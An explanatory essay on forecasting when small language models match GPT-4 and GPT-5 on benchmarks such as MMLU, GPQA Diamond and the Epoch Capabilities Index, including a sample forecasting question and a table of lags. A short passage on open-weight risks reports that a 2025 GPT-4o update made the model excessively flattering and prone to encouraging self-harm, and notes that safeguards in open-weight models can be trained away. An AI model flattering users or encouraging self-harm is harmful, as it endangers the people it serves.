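# Forecasting when small models match GPT-4 and later frontier models on benchmarks

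## What does it mean to ask whether a small model can match GPT-4?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Typically a large and expensive model sets the record on a benchmark, and a much smaller model reaches the same score months or years later. Forecasters try to predict how long that will take. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful case because small models have since passed it on most measures, so anyone can now check earlier predictions against what happened. Forecasters are still trying to predict when small models will pass the leading models that came after GPT-4.

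The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers a neural network uses to turn an input into an output. A small model has fewer parameters than some stated limit, which could reasonably be 40, 15, 10 or 5 billion. A frontier model was among the most capable available when it came out. "Small" describes size and "frontier" describes ability at a given date, so the two are not opposites. For example, in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 flagship and a frontier model, had around 200 billion parameters, roughly a tenth of the usual figure for GPT-4.

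Parameters are also called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download. Users of a closed model instead send requests to the developer's servers, through an app or a programming interface (API). A model's size doesn't determine whether it is open. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, far above any of the limits just given, while OpenAI offers GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of its GPT-5, only through an API. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

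### GPT-4's launch scores

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, as Guzman reported that day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023). The forecasting site Metaculus settled its question *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (2022) on the same date. According to its launch post, *GPT-4*, OpenAI at first limited access to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with a cap on use, and developers who joined a waitlist.

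Two of the scores from that day have become the usual shorthand for "GPT-4 level". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-4's scores as 86.4% on the MMLU benchmark and 67.0% on HumanEval, compared with 70.0% and 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 89.8%, based partly on what they called an educated guess, and GPT-4 scored a few points below that. OpenAI ran the test "5-shot", giving the model five solved examples before each question.

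The same 2020 paper contains an early example of a smaller model beating a bigger one. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, the generation before GPT-3.5. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored close to chance, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. The researchers also tested UnifiedQA, a model with about one sixteenth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3 (11 billion) and extra training on other question-answering datasets. It scored 48.9%.

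*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a test of 164 short Python programming problems. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest. A computer then runs the code against a set of tests, on average 7.7 per problem. People wrote the problems by hand because the models had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it already held solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so GPT-4's score of 67.0% means it solved about 110 problems, and a small model that beats it by one point has solved one or two more.

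These two scores cover only part of GPT-4's reported results. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam and got 92.0% on GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics. OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data, so that score is a less clean target than the others. GPT-4 was weak at competitive programming. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, and its rating on the contest site Codeforces was below the 5th percentile. A small model trained heavily on programming puzzles could overtake GPT-4 there while remaining far behind it on law or medicine, so "matching GPT-4" is meaningful only for a specified test.

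GPT-4 also led other frontier models for an unusually long time. It spent roughly a year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale combining results from many benchmarks. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Rivals of every size took a long time to catch GPT-4, which is a reason for some caution in applying its history to models that led for only a few weeks.

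### The size OpenAI never published

Nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain how many parameters GPT-4 has. The technical report gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", and OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons.

The usual figure for GPT-4's size comes from a leak. On 10 July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023) described GPT-4 as larger than 1 trillion parameters in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, but kept the details for paying subscribers. Those details soon appeared on Twitter, and the technology news site The Decoder summarised them in *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). GPT-4 reportedly has about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the network for each token. It reportedly has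 16 of these parts, called experts, with about 111 billion parameters each (1.78 trillion altogether), and uses two at a time. Its size can therefore be given as its total parameters or as its active parameters, the ones used for each token. The active parameters are the roughly 222 billion in two experts plus whatever parts of the network every token shares.

Forecasters had tried to guess GPT-4's parameter count beforehand. On an early Metaculus question, *How many parameters will GPT-4 have*, the median of 110 people's forecasts was about 3.6 trillion, with the middle half of the distribution running from 1.4 to 8.9 trillion. A second question, from RyanBeck (2022), *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, drew 70 forecasters and had a community figure of 1.765 trillion. That is within about 2% of the leaked number, but the question stayed open until January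 2025. Forecasters had some eighteen months to read the leak, so their agreement with it is hardly independent confirmation. Metaculus closed both questions as "Ambiguous", the second on 17 January 2025, because there was no official answer.

A forecaster can decide whether a small model has matched GPT-4 without knowing GPT-4's size. The forecaster needs GPT-4's score and the small model's parameter count, which are both usually public. GPT-4's size only affects how impressive the match is. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, a model with 10 billion parameters is 180 times smaller than GPT-4. If GPT-4 instead has 1 trillion parameters, the model is 100 times smaller, but the date of the match is the same.

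### Why people want to know

One reason to ask is that smaller models generally cost less to run, and a company deciding whether to build a product on an expensive model wants to know when a cheaper one will be good enough. To produce each token, a conventional ("dense") model has to move all its parameters from memory onto the chip. Patel and Wong calculated that a dense model with a trillion parameters could not generate text as fast as a fast human reader reads, even on a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best then on sale. A model with fewer parameters needs less memory traffic and less computation. At launch, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 and $60 per million output tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability has since fallen roughly five to ten times a year on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics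 and software engineering. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Better chips and tougher competition account for part of these declines, so they don't show how quickly models are shrinking.

Privacy is another motive, since a hospital or law firm may be unwilling to send its files to someone else's servers and would then need a model that fits on its own machines. At the common setting of two bytes per parameter, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters needs 3.6 terabytes of memory, which takes a rack of specialised hardware. A model with ten billion parameters needs 20 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reported that the best open models that can run on such a card trailed the frontier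 by a year or less on several measures.

That finding is also worrying because developers have less control over open-weight models than closed ones. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and change the model after release. When testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model also from OpenAI. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to take those copies back and cannot monitor how they are used. Users can switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model and, with enough further training, undo the safeguards inside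 the model itself.

The lag between the frontier and freely available models is therefore also the time that governments and defenders have to prepare. The news site Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) that the UK government's AI Security Institute had put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That comparison covers open models of any size, and a very large one still needs costly hardware or a rented server, whose owner might notice how it is being used. When an open model is small enough to run on a home computer, there is no server owner to notice. Forecasts about small models should therefore be treated separately from forecasts about open ones, though the two are often mixed up.

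### Lags, base rates and reference classes

The threshold is the score or set of scores that a small model must reach to match a frontier model. The lag is the time from the frontier model's public release to the public release of the first small model that reaches the threshold.

Suppose five past frontier models each set a record, and the first small model to equal each record arrived 9, 11, 14, 16 and 22 months later. Today a new frontier model scores 80% on some test. Three of the five past lags were shorter than 15 months, so the estimated probability that a small model will score 80% within 15 months is 60%. This frequency is the base rate, and the five past cases are the reference class.

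Now suppose that the two slowest cases, 16 and 22 months, both involved tests of factual recall, and that the new test also measures factual recall. In that narrower reference class, no small model caught up within 15 months. Two cases are too few to show that the chance is zero, but 60% now looks too high. The forecaster has to weigh a larger group of loosely similar cases against a tiny group of close ones, and reasonable people will weigh them differently.

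The probability also changes as time passes without a match. After a year, the cases with lags of 9 and 11 months would no longer apply. Only one of the remaining three, the 14-month case, falls before the deadline, so the original class would then give a probability of one in three.

Small models have already matched GPT-4. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, has 35 billion total parameters, of which 3 billion are active. It scores 144.1 on the ECI in Epoch AI's table from August 2026, about 15 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a harder target. It scores 150.0, about six points above Qwen 3.5 Flash, although the margins of error overlap (140.9 to 149.4 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5).

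On narrower tests, someone could already say that a small model matches a frontier model of the same period. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, as comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. Whether comparable results on several benchmarks count as a match depends on how the forecaster wrote the question.

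## How should the threshold and the size limit be defined?

A badly worded question can be impossible to settle even after its deadline. One example is *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* on Manifold, a prediction market where users write the questions and bet play money. A model had to beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on "at least X" major benchmarks, and the question's author said they would specify X later but never did. The winner also had to be open source with a freely available codebase, and traders couldn't agree on whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B qualified. Anyone could download its weights, but Meta had not released everything that went into making it. The market ended as N/A, which cancels the bets.

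To avoid this, an author has to say which GPT-4 is meant, which test counts, how to run it and what "small" means. Each choice can move the date of a match by months.

### Which version of GPT-4?

OpenAI has released several models under the name GPT-4, and they don't perform equally. Epoch AI's August 2026 table gives the original March 2023 release an ECI of 125.8, the June 2023 update 121.7 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo 127.6. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in late 2024. At that rate, the four-point gap between the March and June 2023 versions equals about eight months of progress.

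The June update may not have been worse. The 90% intervals overlap (121.4 to 133.4 for March, 118.4 to 125.2 for June), and the two figures are based partly on different tests. For example, Epoch AI could not get results for the March version on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so it used the June version there.

Even so, the choice of GPT-4 version changes the measured lag. Among models in the August table that are known to have under 40 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, was the first to pass the June 2023 version, a lag of 12 months. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters and came out in December 2024, was the first to pass the March 2023 version, a lag of 21 months.

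Later versions of GPT-4 raise the threshold further. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists 31% for the June 2023 version, 42% for November 2023 and 47% for April 2024. Gemma 2 27B scored 36%, which is above the June 2023 version but below the other two.

The Manifold question *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* specified a test, a margin and a deadline, but not a version of GPT-4. One trader wanted the market to resolve YES on a model called Nemotron, "assuming this means original GPT-4". Another asked whether GPT-4o counted, and a third asked "Which GPT-4?" Developers give each version an identifier (gpt-4-0314 for March 2023, gpt-4-0613 for June), and quoting it would have prevented the confusion. Stating the target score also helps, because developers retire old versions and nobody can test them after that.

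### Which test?

The simplest rule uses a single benchmark, but a small model can match GPT-4 on one benchmark and fall short on another. Phi-4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, while the June 2023 GPT-4 scored 31%. But Phi-4 did slightly worse than GPT-4 on LMArena, a site where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Epoch AI lists Phi-4's rating there as 1,258 and GPT-4's as 1,275. LMArena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a 17-point gap means that voters would choose GPT-4 about 52% of the time.

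An author can instead list several benchmarks, but must then say how many the small model has to win. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of beating GPT-4 on each of five tests. If the results were independent, it would win all five about 33% of the time and at least three about 94% of the time. The gap between these probabilities is smaller in practice because a model that is good at one test tends to be good at others, but it is still big enough to make a forecast badly wrong if the forecaster misreads "all" as "most".

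Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025) set a looser rule. The candidate had to be a Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which differs in design from the usual large language model, and have fewer than 100 billion parameters. It also had to beat GPT-4 on at least half of the benchmarks it shared with a specified part of OpenAI's technical report. This avoids the "X" problem, because the list already exists. However, only benchmarks that someone has run on the new model count, and developers choose which results to publish. A developer who published two results and beat GPT-4 on one would satisfy the rule.

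The choice of judge also affects how hard the threshold is to meet. The question that left out GPT-4's version used AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares pairs of answers, and it accepted "any evaluator". Judges can rank the same answers differently, so a candidate would only need to come within one percentage point of GPT-4 under the judge most favorable to it.

### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

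A composite index is meant to avoid dependence on any one test. A plain average would not work, because few models have taken the same tests, and a model tested only on easy ones would look brilliant. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind the ECI. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. (The index used 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.)

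The method assumes that a single number, C, captures each model's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α, for how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher, along an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 100%.

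Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a collection of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Conversely, if one model scores 39% on WeirdML and another scores 25% on ARC-AGI, both results imply an ECI of about 140, even though the two models have no test in common.

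To do this, Epoch needs the difficulties and slopes, which it gets from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. If the same models keep scoring lower on one benchmark than on another, the first is probably harder. Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

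Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near either extreme reveal little about a model's ability. A model that scores 99% could be slightly or vastly too good for the test. Epoch also publishes a 90% interval around each estimate. The easy way to decide whether a small model has matched GPT-4 is to ignore these intervals and compare the central estimates. A stricter rule would require the small model's whole interval to lie above GPT-4's.

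The stricter rule can give different results from one month to the next, even when the models haven't changed. In Epoch's September 2026 table, the March 2023 GPT-4 has an interval of 120.8 to 130.1. Mistral's Magistral Small, from June 2025, is the first model known to be under 40 billion parameters with an interval entirely above GPT-4's, at 130.4 to 135.5. That would make the lag 27 months. But in the August table, GPT-4's interval reached 133.4 and Magistral Small's started at 127.7, so Magistral Small did not meet the rule.

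Central estimates also move, but less. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change even when nobody has retested it. The March 2023 GPT-4 rose from 125.8 in August to 126.2 in September. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, has more recently put it at 122, which could be a later revision or a mix-up with the June version. A threshold of "an ECI of 126" is therefore slightly different from "an ECI at least equal to GPT-4's".

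A single number like the ECI can't describe a model that is strong in one area and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability estimate predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The index also leaves out human preference ratings, because it needs scores between 0 and 1. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a gain of one point need not mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. This objection is serious for anyone extrapolating a trend in points per year, but it matters less for a threshold question, which depends only on which of two models ranks higher.

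A more practical problem is that Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models and has described its coverage of smaller ones as "spottier". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B came out in September 2024, three months before Phi-4, and scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. It may well have passed the March 2023 GPT-4 first, but it has no ECI in either table, so we can't tell from the index.

### Thresholds close to guessing

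Some of GPT-4's scores make poor thresholds because it did badly on those benchmarks. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond as 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Random guessing should therefore get about 25%, and the June 2023 GPT-4 got 31%.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. GPT-4's launch score of 86.4% on MMLU implies that k is about 82%, so a small model has to know most of the answers to match it. On GPQA Diamond, a score of 31% implies that k is only 8%, so a small model can match GPT-4 by knowing the answers to about 16 questions, or fewer with lucky guesses.

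A model guessing on all 198 questions would get 49 or 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. It would have roughly a 4% chance of getting at least 61 right, which is GPT-4's score of 31%. If ten such models each took the test once, the chance that at least one would match GPT-4 by luck is about one in three.

Measurement error can also change whether a model passes the threshold. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scores 33% on GPQA Diamond in one of Epoch's datasets and 28% in another. Only the first score beats GPT-4's. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, since *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that it was 39% when the benchmark came out. Gemma 2 27B, at 36%, would pass a threshold of 31% but not one of 39%.

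Manifold's *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching [sic] GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?* defined GPT-3.5's level as either 70% on MMLU or 35% on GPQA Diamond. But in Epoch's tests on GPQA Diamond, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 27% to 28%, and even the June 2023 GPT-4 scored below 35%. A better threshold would be well above the guessing rate and well below 100%.

### Under what conditions?

The same model can get quite different scores on the same questions depending on how it is tested. In Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% on GPQA Diamond when it saw no solved examples, wrote out its reasoning and answered once. It scored 67.2%, or 7.8 points higher, when it saw five examples and its final answer was the most common of 32 attempts.

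Written reasoning can matter as much. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly. Their ECIs in the September table are 144.8 and 139.0, respectively. GPT-4's launch scores predate models that reason this way by default, so a modern small model that writes thousands of words per question uses much more computation per answer than a small model from 2023 would have. That may be fair, since users can let the model reason for as long as they like. But the forecast is then about what a small model can do with plenty of time, so a question writer who cares about speed or cost should cap the number of tokens.

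Tools raise a similar issue. A model that can run code can check its answer to a programming problem before submitting it. A model that can search the web or a large local database doesn't need to store as many facts in its parameters, which defeats much of the purpose of a size limit. The GPT-3.5 question on Manifold allowed reasoning, permitted at most five examples on MMLU and none on GPQA, and excluded models trained directly on the task, but it didn't mention search.

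Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself and found no statistically significant differences from the scores eight companies had published for their own models. The largest difference was 2.8 points. Epoch tested only one leading model per company, so the result is weak evidence about small models from less closely watched developers. An independent run is an inexpensive precaution, although it wouldn't detect a score inflated by contamination (test questions in the training data).

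### What counts as small?

The total and active parameter counts of a mixture of experts can put it on opposite sides of a limit.

Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, has 109 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. Its ECI of 130.5 is above that of the March 2023 GPT-4. Scout therefore counts as a small model that has matched GPT-4 if the size limit is 40 billion active parameters, but not if the limit is 40 billion total parameters.

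Whether to count active or total parameters depends on why someone is asking. The active count is a fair guide to the computation needed for each token, and so to speed and running cost. By that measure, Llama 4 Scout resembles a 17-billion-parameter model. But different tokens use different experts, so all 109 billion parameters normally have to be in memory, where they take up 218 gigabytes at two bytes each. The total count is therefore the better measure for a person who wants to run the model at home, or for a government worried that many people could.

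In this case the choice doesn't change the date for the 40-billion class, because Phi-4 had passed GPT-4 four months earlier. It matters more in the smaller classes. Qwen 3.5 Flash, with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, qualifies for every class by its active count but only for the largest by its total.

The GPT-3.5 question on Manifold measures size in gigabytes instead, and it allows quantised models, which store each parameter in fewer bits. A limit in gigabytes is closest to what a home user cares about, but the number of parameters it allows depends on compression. Eight gigabytes can hold 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each or 16 billion at 4 bits. Traders' average expectation for the smallest qualifying model was 1.83 gigabytes, which could mean about 0.9 billion parameters at 16 bits or 3.7 billion at 4 bits. Compression can also lower a model's scores, so under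 a memory limit the score has to come from the same compressed version whose size is counted.

A parameter limit does not account for external databases, so a model with 5 billion parameters and 500 gigabytes of indexed text would count as small. A system in which a small model passes hard questions to a second model would also count as small, unless the limit applies to their combined parameters.

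Finally, a size limit can only be applied to a model whose size is known. OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count of GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024 and has an ECI of 126.9, about a point above the March 2023 GPT-4. If it has fewer than 40 billion parameters, a small model passed GPT-4 five months before Phi-4 did. One trader on the HRM question asked whether a low-confidence estimate from Epoch would count as "solid evidence" of a model's size. The question's author agreed to wait up to a month for better information and then use the best estimate available. That guarantees an answer, but when a model's size is undisclosed, traders are partly betting on someone's estimate of it.

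### A model question

The text below uses GPT-5 as its target because the question of when small models match GPT-4 is already settled. Another reason is that Epoch defines GPT-5's ECI as 150, so the threshold has no margin of error.

Epoch could still revise the index. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores and lets the resolver adjust them if their meaning changes. The version here requires less judgement because it compares both models in the same table. If Epoch never scores the small model, the fallback is to use GPT-5's scores on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Both scores are far above what guessing would produce.

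> **Will a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters match GPT-5 by 31 December 2027?**
>
> 1. The target is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, at high reasoning effort.
> 2. A candidate matches GPT-5 if its central ECI estimate is at least as high as GPT-5's in the last table that Epoch AI publishes on or before 31 March 2028. Overlapping intervals make no difference. If Epoch changes its method or scale, the resolver compares the two models in the new table.
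> 3. If that table has no ECI for a candidate, the candidate matches GPT-5 if it scores at least 85% on GPQA Diamond and at least 87% on MMLU-Pro. Both results must be public by 31 March 2028.
> 4. For the tests in rule 3, someone other than the developer must run the model and publish the settings. The model sees no solved examples and gives one answer per question, without voting. It may write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning per question. It may not use tools, web search or an external database. For the ECI, Epoch's settings apply.
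> 5. The limit applies to total parameters, including every expert and any other model that helps to produce the answer. Quantisation does not change the count. If the results come from a quantised version, that version must be publicly available by the deadline in rule 7.
> 6. By 31 March 2028, the developer must have stated the parameter count, or anyone must be able to count the parameters in the published weights. Outside estimates do not count.
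> 7. The public must be able to download the model or use it through an API by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. The licence does not matter, and the weights need not be open.
> 8. Suspected contamination does not disqualify a score. A score does not count if the developer, the tester or Epoch has withdrawn it by 31 March 2028.
> 9. The question resolves YES if at least one model meets these conditions, and NO otherwise.

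## When did small models pass GPT-4?

Microsoft's Phi-4 was the first small model to pass the original GPT-4 on the ECI, the broadest measure available. It did so in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release. On individual tests, small models first passed GPT-4 as early as April 2024 or as late as 2025 or 2026. The date depends heavily on how small the model has to be.

The table lists the earliest known cases of small models passing GPT-4. Lags are counted from calendar month to calendar month, starting in March 2023 for the original GPT-4 and in June 2023 for the June version, which supplied the GPQA Diamond and LMArena scores. "At most" marks cases where an earlier model may well have passed GPT-4. A model that passes GPT-4 in a smaller size class also counts for every larger one.

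| Test and GPT-4's score | Size limit (billions of parameters) | First model on record | Score | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, March 2023 version (125.8) | 40 and 15 | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 131.0 | Dec 2024 | 21 |
| | 10 | None; best is Phi-3-small (Microsoft) | 121.4 | Apr 2024 | No crossing recorded |
| | 5 | None; best is Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 116.8 | Apr 2024 | No crossing recorded |
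| ECI, June 2023 version (121.7) | 40 | Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 122.3 | Jun 2024 | 12 |
| | 15 | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 131.0 | Dec 2024 | 18 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science (31%) | 40 and 15 | Phi-3 Medium (Microsoft) | 33% | Apr 2024 | 10 |
| | 10 | EXAONE-Deep-7.8B (LG) | 62.6% | Mar 2025 | At most 21 |
| | 5 | Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 55.9% | Apr 2025 | At most 22 |
| LMArena, human votes (1,275) | 40 | Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 1,286 | Jun 2024 | 12 |
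| | 15 | None; best is Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1,258 | Dec 2024 | No crossing recorded |
| MMLU, exam questions (86.4%) | 10 | Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 88.2% | Feb 2026 | At most 35 |
| HumanEval, short programs (67.0%) | 15 | Phi-3 Medium (Microsoft) | 67.8% | Apr 2024 | At most 13 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic (80.9) | 15 | Qwen2.5-14B (Alibaba) | 85.5 | Sep 2024 | At most 18 |
| MATH, competition problems (no launch score) | 15 | Qwen2.5-14B (Alibaba) | 75.6% | Sep 2024 | At most 18 |
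| GSM8K, school mathematics (92.0%) | 10, base models only | None; best is Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 84.5% | Apr 2025 | No crossing recorded |
| Codeforces, contest programming (392) | 10 | Gemma 4 E2B (Google) | 633 | Apr 2026 | At most 37 |

### The composite index

In Epoch AI's August 2026 table, the first open-weight model to score above the March 2023 GPT-4 is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with 129.0. The 70-billion-parameter version, released the same day, fell short by less than half a point. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4 in September 2024 with 129.1, and Phi-4 did so in December with 131.0. In under five months, the size of the smallest open-weight model above GPT-4 fell from 405 billion parameters to about 14 billion. Epoch rounds Phi-4 up to 15 billion, but *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives its size as 14 billion, so it belongs in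 the class below 15 billion.

The June 2023 GPT-4 has a lower ECI, and Gemma 2 27B passed it in June 2024. Phi-4 was the first scored model under 15 billion parameters to pass it, a lag of 18 months for that size class.

Phi-4 also scores higher than the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (127.6), which had been out for eight months. Phi-4's lag is therefore 21, 18 or 8 months, depending on which version of GPT-4 it is measured from. A forecaster estimating how long small models take to match a new frontier model should use the March 2023 release, because the later versions were updates to a model that rivals were already trying to match.

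### Models under 10 billion parameters

No model with fewer than 10 billion parameters has an ECI as high as either the March or the June 2023 GPT-4. Phi-3-small, with 7.4 billion parameters, came closest with a score of 121.4, which is 0.3 points below the June version. Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, scores 119.4. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, has the highest score among models under 5 billion.

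Models this small may already have caught GPT-4. The best scores in both classes date from April 2024 because Epoch AI hasn't scored the newer models. Its table lists Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, for example, but gives no ECI for either. Statisticians call an observation like this censored, meaning that the event hasn't happened yet or nobody measured it, so the data give only a bound on the lag.

Other results suggest that small models did pass GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that Qwen3.5-9B, one of its early-2026 small models, beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on both MMLU-Pro (82.5% to 80.8%) and GPQA Diamond (81.7% to 80.1%). OpenAI's model has an ECI of 140.6, about 15 points above the original GPT-4. Developers tend to publish comparisons that suit them, and the ECI includes other kinds of test on which a small model might do worse. But Qwen3.5-9B seems very unlikely to score so far below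 gpt-oss-120b on the index that it would only match GPT-4.

The true date is probably earlier still. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-4B, released in April 2025, 55.9% on GPQA Diamond, and Abdin and colleagues got 56.1% for Phi-4 on GPQA. If the two models are about equally capable overall, a model with under 5 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 within 25 months. But one test is weak evidence that they are, and GPQA favours models that reason at length, as Qwen3-4B did here and Phi-4 did not.

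### GPQA Diamond and LMArena

In Epoch AI's dataset of models that fit on a gaming graphics card, Phi-3 Medium was the first to pass GPT-4's 31% on GPQA Diamond, scoring 33%. But Abdin and colleagues measured the same model at 31.2%, about the same as GPT-4. A cautious forecaster would therefore count Gemma 2 27B, which scored 36% two months later, as the first small model to pass GPT-4.

The dataset has a large gap for models under 10 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 30% in April 2024, one point below GPT-4. The first listed model in that class to beat GPT-4 is EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, from the South Korean company LG, which scored 62.6% in March 2025, double GPT-4's score. Such a large jump is unlikely to have happened in one step. An unlisted model probably passed GPT-4 between those dates, so the true lag is probably shorter than 21 months.

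Models far below 5 billion parameters have since passed GPT-4 too. Qwen reports GPQA scores of 40.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and 51.6% for the newer Qwen3.5-2B. The smallest model in that comparison, Qwen3.5-0.8B, scored 11.9%. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so something other than a lack of knowledge must be lowering its score. Perhaps it often fails to finish its reasoning or to give an answer in the required form.

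The results on LMArena are quite different. Gemma 2 27B has a rating of 1,286 to GPT-4's 1,275, so voters would prefer it about 52% of the time. No model under 15 billion parameters in Epoch's dataset has matched GPT-4's rating. Phi-4 is 17 points below it, and the best model under 10 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B, is 50 points below, so voters would choose Llama 3 8B over GPT-4 about 43% of the time. These size classes are censored as well, because the dataset ends in August 2025 and has no LMArena rating for several of the newer small models, including Qwen3 14B. The missing models could easily have passed GPT-4.

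### MMLU

Phi-4 passed GPT-4 on the ECI composite but fell short of it on MMLU, scoring 84.8% to GPT-4's 86.4%, a difference of more than 200 questions. Much larger models also scored below GPT-4 on MMLU. In tests by Abdin and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B scored 86.3% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.3%. A model can pass another on the ECI without beating it on every benchmark, and Phi-4's lead on other benchmarks outweighed its small deficit on MMLU. On GPQA Diamond, for example, it beat the June 2023 GPT-4 by more than 25 points.

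When a small model first passed GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU is hard to determine because many developers now report scores on MMLU-Redux, a version of the test with corrected questions and answers. On that version, Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% in April 2025 and Qwen3-4B scored 83.7%. Qwen reports 91.1% for Qwen3.5-9B and 88.8% for Qwen3.5-4B.

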